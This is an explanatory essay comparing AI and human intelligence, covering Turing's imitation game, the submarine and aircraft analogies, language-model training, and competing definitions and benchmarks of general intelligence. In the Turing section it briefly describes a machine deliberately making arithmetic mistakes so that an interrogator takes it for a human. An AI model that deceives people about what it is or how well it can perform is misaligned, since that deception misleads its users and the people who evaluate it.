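# Can AI that does not think like a human still outperform humans, and what does "intelligence" mean in that comparison?

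## What does it mean to say that a machine does not think like a human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Some of these machines already outperform people at some of these tasks. Arguments about what that means tend to confuse whether the machines think, or think as people do, with how well they perform. The British mathematician Alan Turing encountered this distinction before the field had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed a test for machine thought and then raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does."

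The test, which Turing called the imitation game, began as a parlour game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later accounts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, simplify this to a person, a machine and an interrogator who must tell which is which. The questions can be about almost anything. Turing preferred this test to the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

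Turing raised an objection to his own imitation game by reversing the roles. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Nobody would conclude that the man can't think, so we shouldn't conclude that a machine can't think because it fails to pass for a man. Turing called the objection "very strong", but answered that if some machine does play the game well, we need not be troubled by it.

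That is fair for machines that pass Turing's test, but the test does not settle whether a machine that fails thinks in its own way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly reads Turing as offering a sufficient condition for thinking, not a necessary one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a capable machine that refused to lie would fail when asked "Are you a machine?" French (2000), in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, argues that typed answers can reveal even bodily differences, so only a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy" of a person would pass. He concludes that the test is not a reasonable measure of general machine intelligence. Hayes, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, thinks that researchers should stop aiming to pass it altogether.

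In one of Turing's sample questions for the imitation game, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the answer comes back as 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he says that an interrogator could identify a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and that a machine built for the game would therefore make mistakes on purpose. The game rewards outward similarity, which means producing the same answers, successes and errors as people do. Effectiveness is how well a system achieves a stated goal, counting accuracy, speed, cost, reliability and range of tasks. The two conflict here because the machine has to do arithmetic less accurately to pass as human.

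### Submarines and aircraft

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) said in *The threats to computing science*, a conference keynote, that whether machines can think is about as relevant as "whether Submarines Can Swim". Whether we call a submarine's movement swimming makes no difference to when it arrives across the ocean.

People usually quote this line in support of machine intelligence, but in the same talk Dijkstra mocked the "fundamental dogma" that machines can do whatever we do, only better and cheaper, and complained at length about word processors and the telephone company's computer. He thought the question of whether machines can think was idle, and he separately doubted how well they perform.

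The linguist Noam Chomsky has made the same comparison, and *on subs and witticism*, a mailing-list post (palma, 2002), suggests without giving any evidence that it was originally his. In *Thought*, a recorded talk, he uses it to make a slightly different point. He says that if you want to call what submarines do swimming, then they swim, and if you don't, they don't. Somebody once told him that in Japanese people "fly", though in English they don't. Chomsky sees these as questions about how we use words, which no fact about submarines or passengers would settle.

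The other common comparison is with aircraft. After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Many early aviators studied birds closely, Otto Lilienthal above all, but working aircraft came from an understanding of lift, stability and control. The laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, whether a bird's or an aircraft's.

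The analogies show that nature's way of doing a job need not be the only way or the best. An aircraft, for example, carries more than any bird and carries it faster. So we can't conclude that a machine is unable to do as well as a human just because it works differently.

We can say what an aircraft is for without mentioning birds, and we can measure how well it does with a clock and a set of scales. The comparison with aircraft doesn't prove that we can do the same for thinking, and people disagree about whether we can. We say that planes fly but hesitate to say that submarines swim, perhaps because "swim" suggests moving one's limbs and "fly" doesn't require flapping. "Think" could go either way, or it could be a harder case than both. Nintil's blog post *All aboard the Turing Submarine* objects that if thinking involves consciousness, or understanding what one is doing, then the dispute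 is no longer about words. Whether a system is conscious, and to what degree, doesn't depend on what we call thinking.

The analogies also can't show that another mechanism exists for any particular mental task. We know there is a second way to fly because people built airplanes. To find out whether there is a second way to write a novel or run a company, somebody has to build a machine to do it and test it.

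### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a machine does not think like a human may mean any of these:

- It gives different answers. It lacks outward similarity.
- It uses a different process. It lacks inward similarity, which means reaching answers by the same kind of process as people do.
- It consists of different material, silicon and metal where we have nerve cells.
- It has no experience. There is nothing that being the machine feels like.

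None of these implies any of the others, although people slide between them all the time.

Of the ways a machine can differ from a human, material is the easiest to separate from how it thinks. Turing pointed out that the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have run on wheels and cards. With enough storage and time, it could have carried out any program that an electronic computer can. Turing therefore considered the use of electricity in both computers and brains a superficial similarity, and suggested looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

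Answers and process come apart too. Turing's example is the differential analyser, a calculating machine of his day that worked with continuously varying quantities, where a digital computer moves in discrete steps. Ask it for the value of pi and the answer will be slightly off. A digital computer can't predict the exact error, but it can pick at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with 3.14 coming up 55 per cent of the time, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two apart. The computer reproduces the other machine's pattern of mistakes with none of its workings. (The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that this trick covers every continuous machine, and Turing needed it to, because he accepted that the nervous system is one.)

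A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a careful person, but faster and without slips. It is made of different material, and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. Yet it adds column by column and carries, as children learn to do at school. Turing described digital computers as machines meant to do what a human clerk with a rule book could do. The similarity disappears at the level of hardware, since transistors switching on and off are nothing like neurons. Whether two processes are of the same kind depends on how closely one looks, so anyone who claims or denies that a machine's process resembles a human's should say at what level.

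How it feels to play chess is poor evidence that grandmasters think differently from chess programs, even though these programs look like the clearest case of machines that don't think like humans. Deep Blue went through about 200 million move sequences a second, and it seems obvious that no grandmaster does that. McDermott asks, "How do you know?" Grandmasters are not aware of searching that many, but they are not aware of most of what their brains do. He asks us to suppose that much of their skill lies in comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. The right move would simply occur to them, while a computer making the same comparisons would look laborious and blind because we could watch it make them. McDermott thinks grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue did, and that seems right, but claims about process need outside evidence, such as how long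 people take, where they go wrong and in what order they do things.

Turing noticed that people stop being impressed by what a machine can do once they hear how it does it, because the method must be mechanical and so strikes them as "really rather base". He thought many claims that "a machine will never do X" were disguised complaints that machines lack conscious experience. His example was Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Jefferson's demand concerns the cause of the sonnet, so a machine could write a better poem than a human and still not meet it.

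Only a difference in answers bears directly on effectiveness. A machine that gave exactly our answers, errors included, at our speed and cost, could not outperform us, so a machine has to differ outwardly in some way to do better. Process, material and experience matter to performance only if good answers depend on them. That may be true for some tasks, and Nintil leaves room for it by holding that an engineer can ignore consciousness unless the desired behaviour turns out to require it. But a sceptic who relies on that dependence has to argue for it, not just point out the difference.

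### How a language model comes by its answers

The systems at the centre of the present debate are harder to place than calculators, because nobody wrote down the method that they follow.

A neural network is a program that does a lot of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the dots of an image or pieces of text, and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable "weights", adds up the results, applies a simple rule (such as turning negative totals into zero) and passes the outcome on. The name comes from a loose resemblance to nerve cells. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives an example and its output differs from the target. A procedure called backpropagation works out whether raising each weight slightly would make this error larger or smaller, and every weight is then changed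 a little to reduce the error. After a vast number of these changes, the network works, but its developers cannot readily tell how by looking at the weights. Turing expected something like this of learning machines, writing that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its developers split an enormous amount of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the original text. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good replies, so that it follows instructions. Because people wrote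 most of the original text, learning to predict it pushes the model towards sounding like people. This training doesn't directly push the model to work out its predictions the way a person would, because it accepts any calculation that predicts the text well.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward, without showing the system what a human would do. Turing sketched the idea in 1950, proposing that punishment would make the behaviour just before it less likely to recur and reward would make it more likely. He added that this presupposes no feelings in the machine. In the modern version, a program plays a game or writes a solution to a problem and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Turing also saw the drawback that a learner taught by rewards and punishments alone receives no more information than they carry. His example was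 a child who had to learn a poem by guessing and took a blow for every wrong guess. Language model developers reduce this problem by teaching the model to predict text first, then rewarding it for correct answers, often after it has written out intermediate steps. At that stage, the score itself does not favour human methods over others that work equally well.

Turing hoped to build a "child machine" and educate it. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that today's systems can pass for human, whereas the machines Turing imagined would be inspired by the developing human cortex, use little energy and grow up much as children do.

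Of the four claims, then, it is plainly true that a language model is made of different material from a human. The claim that it gives different answers is half true, because its prose reads like ours but its mistakes are often unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within one subject. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed. We need experiments to find out how closely its process resembles ours, because the design alone doesn't show this. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses them for their likeness to a brain.

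### What AI researchers were trying to build

Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on the goal. In the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort the aims of AI research by whether researchers care about thought or behaviour, and whether they measure success against people or against an ideal of rationality, which loosely means doing the right thing.

| | Measured against people | Measured against an ideal |
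|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reproduce the steps of human thought | Draw correct inferences |
| Acting | Behave as a person would | Choose the action with the best expected outcome |

The imitation game belongs under acting humanly, since it requires outward similarity to people. Thinking humanly requires the internal process to be similar too. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built the General Problem Solver around 1960, checked whether it solved problems and also compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems. Thinking rationally is the logicians' project of deriving true conclusions from true premises.

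Early researchers often confused these aims. They would argue that a program that did well at a task must be a good model of the mind, or that a good model of the mind must do well at the task. Neither conclusion follows, as the calculator and the chess engine show. Acting rationally became the dominant aim, partly because researchers can define it mathematically. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent, without mentioning people, as anything that acts to get the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it can't be sure. Acting rationally doesn't require reasoning. For example, pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex, and it works better than careful deliberation.

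## Which definitions of intelligence require resemblance to humans?

Russell and Norvig's rational agent acts as well as it can in whatever situation it is in. A thermostat arguably does that too, but nobody considers it as intelligent as a physicist. A definition of intelligence must therefore also specify which situations count and how much. Researchers have done this in very different ways, and a few also require the system to work in a particular way internally.

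### Achieving goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condenses them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paper then turns this definition into a formula. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game or a maze. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, then chooses an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess.

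The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

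Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 2 bits and a weight of 1/4, and a complex one with a complexity of 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. Agent A earns 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one.

- Agent A: 1/4 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.25
- Agent B: 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 1 ≈ 0.231

A ranks higher, even though B collects more reward overall and A is useless in one of the two environments. B's perfect score in the complex environment adds only about 0.03, which doesn't make up for the 0.05 it loses in the simple one.

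Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, if an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits all four numbers and continues with 58.

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only on the rewards it earns, so the agent could be a program, a person pressing buttons or a table of ready-made answers too big for anyone to build. A system wholly unlike humans could therefore count as intelligent, and might even outscore them. Nobody has run the test, but Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score that well against some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

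A system that is superhuman at only one thing, such as Deep Blue at chess, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. They rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after each observation, since that learner can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. Their measure also ignores the computing resources a system uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Universal intelligence is therefore not quite the same as effectiveness, which takes computing resources into account.

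The most damaging objection is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the computer that runs the program, and there are infinitely many possible "reference machines". A different reference machine could swap the complexities in the toy case, so that the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 2. Agent A would then score about 0.031 and agent B 0.275, and the ranking would flip without either agent changing its behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to define, is "entirely subjective".

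Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the ranking can depend on the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine was simple. Another reply is to allow only reference machines that can imitate some standard machine with a short program, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, somebody then has to choose the standard machine. The objection seems right to me that the scale isn't neutral. But whichever reference machine we choose, an agent's reward still depends only on what it does, not on its method.

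Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number puzzle doesn't really answer this objection, because it shows what testers reward, not that simple explanations are more often true. In practice, nobody can compute Υ for a real system either, because no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness worked on a computable estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

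### Learning from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argues that measuring performance is not enough to measure intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill at a known task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes a general ability that would work for other things too. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers instead.

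Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical apparatus, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He weights each task by how much we value it and then averages over a chosen range of tasks. The terms in the formula are:

- Skill is how well the system performs after learning.
- Priors are the relevant information that the system has before it starts to learn the task.
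- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what was enough during training.

A small example from the paper illustrates generalisation difficulty. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A learner that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get −0.1 right.

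Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience worth 0.3 and the second needs 0.9, the first scores 1.25 and the second 0.5. They end up equally good at the task, but Chollet counts the first as more intelligent. A chess engine whose programmers built in everything it needs scores close to zero however well it plays, because nothing is left for it to generalise.

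Chollet's formula doesn't require human methods either, but he insists on human tasks. He thinks human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. No system is good at every conceivable task, so we have to choose which ones to count, and Chollet says those relevant to humans are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He calls a human frame of reference "necessary", while allowing that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value. An alien system could be highly intelligent over its own range of tasks, but to compare it with us, we would need tasks that both it and we can learn.

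This is the thinking behind his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed outline. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and anything else that people learn from their culture. They assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: that the world contains objects, that some objects pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. Humans seem to be born with this knowledge and share much of it with other animals. A machine that starts without it is at a disadvantage, so ARC assumes that solvers resemble humans somewhat in what they know at the start, but not in how they solve the puzzles.

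*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. I think this is a serious problem. We call people intelligent partly for what they can do with what they already know, and a doctor is no less intelligent for having needed thirty years of training. Chollet had already written that many definitions can be valid and that his is meant to steer research towards flexible systems, which is a good reason to use it for that purpose. But a system could be unintelligent by his definition and still beat us at everything we care about, if somebody had paid for enough training.

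### Matching or beating people

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually measure systems against humans. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could fit this description without resembling a human.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that nobody could assess this, because testers would have to check an ever-growing set of tasks. But the charter only specifies "most", so testing a representative sample of paid work might be enough. A bigger worry is that economic value is a poor guide to intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating an AI as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that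 the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a finer scale, "Levels of AGI", which rates performance and generality separately. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "Emerging" system performs roughly at the level of an unskilled person, a "Competent" one at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counted as a narrow Virtuoso, while general systems of around 2024 were only Emerging.

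In this scheme, a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills (*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, 2024). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that how the system does this is irrelevant. It also reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the scheme allows only "narrow" and "general" systems. They propose five degrees of generality instead. This would fix the problem while still disregarding how a system works, so a system with methods unlike a human's could qualify under either version.

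Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. They adapt human tests to cover ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

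| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
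| Total | 27% | 57% |

Newer models have overtaken OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5, but I know of no published scores for the newer models on the full set of tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the scores from 2025. It also notes that the ten domains leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, that are included in the theory of human intelligence.

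The total also depends on how you add up the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall but nothing for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, which the total would hide. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with geometric means, which multiply scores together instead of adding them, so that one very low score drags down the rest. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average for the domain is 80 out of 100, and its geometric mean is 6.3. (Strictly it should be zero, so the calculation seems to put a tiny number in place of the zero.)

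Hendrycks and colleagues don't require a system to work like a human internally, but their test does require a human range of abilities. One of the speed tests, for example, is drawing circles with a mouse. A system that can't hear loses up to 10 points, and exceptional ability elsewhere can't make up for them. Even a system that proves new theorems can't earn more than the 10 points available for school and early university mathematics. A system whose strengths were wholly different from ours therefore couldn't score 100 per cent, even if it was more useful than any human.

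Hendrycks and colleagues also discount some of the ways machines get round their weaknesses. A language model that can't store memories may reread a very long record of past events, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they hide a lack of real breadth. You could object that this penalises machines for not doing things our way, and that people use notebooks too. They reply that the workarounds are inefficient and break down on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the problem is performance, and a workaround that didn't break down would deserve full credit.

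Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that human intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the test taker isn't just a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions. This assumption is safe for people but not for computers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore specify tasks instead of a fixed list of questions, and advise testers to rephrase the questions or use new ones. That helps against memorised answers, but it can't show that a machine that passes also has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

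The comparison itself also has gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for its tested foundations and clarity about whom it compares machines with, but criticizes it for not settling whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes another list of human cognitive abilities, says existing measures of AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

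The philosopher Nick Bostrom also measures machines against people when he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine doesn't qualify because it exceeds us in only one domain. The definition doesn't require any particular method, so a superintelligence could think very differently from us. "Of interest" is vague, since somebody has to decide which domains count. This seems hard to avoid, but it matters less for a system that is far ahead almost everywhere than for one that is ahead in some domains and behind in others.

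### Working the way people do

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way humans do, from human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as humans do. They call the two "logically independent", and their "True Intelligence" is the human-like kind.

They give five conditions that a tester can check by examining how a system is organised:

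- It has a body and combines what its senses tell it.
- It has core directives, roughly like drives, which shape how it organises what it learns.
- It builds and revises structures of knowledge as it goes along.
- It has many specialised parts with dense connections between them.
- It has a layer that coordinates those parts.

A sixth feature, "interconnectedness", is supposed to emerge from the others, but they admit they can't measure it independently. They don't require biological tissue or conscious experience, so a silicon machine could qualify. A system with a wholly different internal organisation could not, however well it performed.

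One argument for a definition that requires resemblance to humans is that measuring performance gives researchers no guidance on what to build. That may be true, but it concerns how to run a research programme rather than what intelligence is. Early aviators also needed guidance, and aerodynamics was more useful to them than copying birds.

Their better argument is that a test score reflects exposure as well as ability. We don't call a competent adult unintelligent for not knowing a subject he has never come across. A machine may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it has never seen the material, and it may pass because the answers were in its training data. This is a good objection to many tests, but the natural remedy is to control for what the system has already seen, as Chollet tries to do, and this doesn't require the system to be organised like a human.

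Subasioglu and Subasioglu also discuss a recent article in *Nature* in which Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues concede that nobody can explain in detail how these models acquired their abilities, but think that performance should decide whether they qualify. Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that researchers who can't explain their field's successes have no principled way to plan its next decade.

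The main trouble with a process definition is that it can settle the question by how it defines the word. On this definition, a machine that meets none of the five conditions isn't truly intelligent, even if it does better medical research than anyone alive. Subasioglu and Subasioglu more or less accept this. They say that their definition is a stipulation, not an account of what the word has always meant, and that a system which merely mimics an ability could be more useful than one which has it. I find this reply honest, but it means nobody can use True Intelligence to argue that machines won't outperform us.

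Other process definitions require genuine understanding or conscious experience, which are much harder to check. Legg and Hutter argue that a broad enough test of performance will detect understanding if it makes a measurable difference to performance, and that otherwise it doesn't matter to someone who wants a machine that works.

### Replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence"

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, want to drop the term AGI. They argue that people call human intelligence general because we can't see our own blind spots. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He isn't good at chess compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest of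 us. Humans also can't navigate by echolocation, as some animals do.

Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. Because the definition emphasises learning, a system needn't have all these skills from the start, and the natural measure is how fast it learns a new one. They expect specialised systems to do better than general ones because energy and computing power are limited, and what a system uses for one task isn't available for another. Of the definitions here, this is perhaps the most favourable to a system unlike us, since it also counts important things that no human can do.

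Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that brains are general in the same sense as computers, because a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides seem to be right, because Hassabis and Musk mean what a brain could learn without practical limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues mean what it can learn with them. The practical limits matter more when comparing actual people with actual machines.

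Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because the list of tasks to check keeps growing, but "anything important" in the new term's definition is just as open-ended. As they say, speed of learning gives testers something to measure, but testers would still have to choose which tasks to measure it on.

### A chess engine, a language model, a crow and a human

The table below applies the definitions to a modern chess engine, a language model, a crow and a human. The percentages and the "Emerging" rating come from published assessments. The other entries are my reading of what each definition implies. Those for the crow are the least certain, because these tests are rarely designed with crows in mind. The crow probably ranks above the chess engine on universal intelligence and learning efficiency, even though the engine can defeat any human at chess.

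| Definition | Chess engine | Language model | Crow | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very low, as it can do only one thing | Not measured, but probably far above the engine | Not measured, but it can learn in many settings | Not measured, and perhaps below some learning algorithms |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet's definition) | Near zero if its skill is built in | Vast training counts against it; depends on how it handles new tasks | Fair on a crow's tasks, hard to compare on ours | High on human tasks |
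| OpenAI's charter | No | Not shown for most paid work | No | Serves as the yardstick |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, but narrow | Emerging, as of about 2024 | Outside the scheme, which rates AI | Skilled adults set the percentiles |
| Well-educated adult, ten domains | Close to 0% | 27% (GPT-4), 57% (GPT-5) | Low, as many tests need language | 100% for a highly proficient adult |
| Superintelligence | No | Not shown in virtually all domains | No | No |
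| True Intelligence | No | No, as it lacks a body and probably other conditions | May meet several conditions | Serves as the model |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | No, as it can't learn other tasks | Not shown for everything important | No | No, as it would have to exceed humans |

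## Is there a single scale on which AI can be above or below humans?

A crow outranks a chess engine on some of these definitions and not on others. This is awkward for anyone who wants to say that AI is simply above or below us, because "above" suggests a scale, like height. Discussions of AI progress often assume one, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AGI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence and argue against it in four steps:

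1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well in some and badly in others.
3. There is no privileged way to list these kinds or to decide how much each one counts.
4. So any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary.

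The first step is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. For the second, they point out how narrow our own range is. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, and we would do poorly if judged on a dolphin's tasks.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Suppose somebody lists every type of mental task, weights them, tests a system on all of them and gives it an intelligence score of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that somebody else could always build an about equally plausible measure that gives a very different result. Taking humans as the standard doesn't help, because then we have to explain why we didn't choose apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, even though they do poorly at some human tasks, such as spelling.

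*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. It defines general ability as average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within stated limits on time, memory and computing power. Unless the tasks and limits are specified, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false. "Human-level" has the same problem, because people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools.

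"Arbitrary" is a bit strong, though, because a hospital that wants a diagnostic system has good reasons to care about diagnosis and not about chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, so their argument is compatible with a scale that serves a particular purpose, but not with one that ranks all minds regardless of purpose.

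### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose we test a person and an AI on mathematics, writing and planning a long project. We then improve the AI's planning and test it again.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Equal weights | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AI | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 78 |
| Improved AI | 95 | 90 | 75 | 86.7 | 89 |

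With equal weights, the person narrowly beats the original AI. If planning counts for only a fifth of the total, the AI wins easily. The two tie when planning has a weight of about 31 per cent and the other two share the rest equally, and the scores give us no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

The result of equal weighting depends on how we divide up the abilities, so it isn't a neutral choice. If we split mathematics into algebra and geometry, with the AI scoring 95 on both, its average over four subjects is 75 and it beats the person, even though neither has become better or worse at anything.

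Even if we agree on the weights, we also have to agree on how to combine the scores. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the original AI has an ordinary average of 78. A geometric mean with the same weights, which very low scores pull down more, gives it 68.1, and the person is ahead again.

The improved AI is ahead in every subject, so it scores higher overall whatever the weights are. We don't need a scale to say that one system is better than another at everything on a list.

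An AI can trail a person in one subject and still come out ahead under almost any weighting. If the improved AI scored 69 in planning instead of 75, the person would win overall only if planning counted for more than 95 per cent of the total. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses "smarter-than-human" in roughly this way, to mean that the AI would do better than the most competent humans in a fair comparison across a wide range of difficult tasks, even if top humans were still better at a few of them. This definition needs no numerical scale, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what is fair.

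### When the list contains every possible task

One way to avoid choosing which environments to test is to include them all. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure covers every environment a computer could simulate, but the weight it gives each one depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter show how much this choice can distort the measure.

For any agent, we can design an environment in which the button it presses first leads to no reward ever again, while starting with any other button leads to the maximum reward forever. Leike and Hutter prove that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. With that machine, the agent scores at most 0.001 out of 1, while any agent that starts with a different button scores at least 0.999.

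Their proof uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI, but with a different machine it scores close to the bottom. They also show that on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

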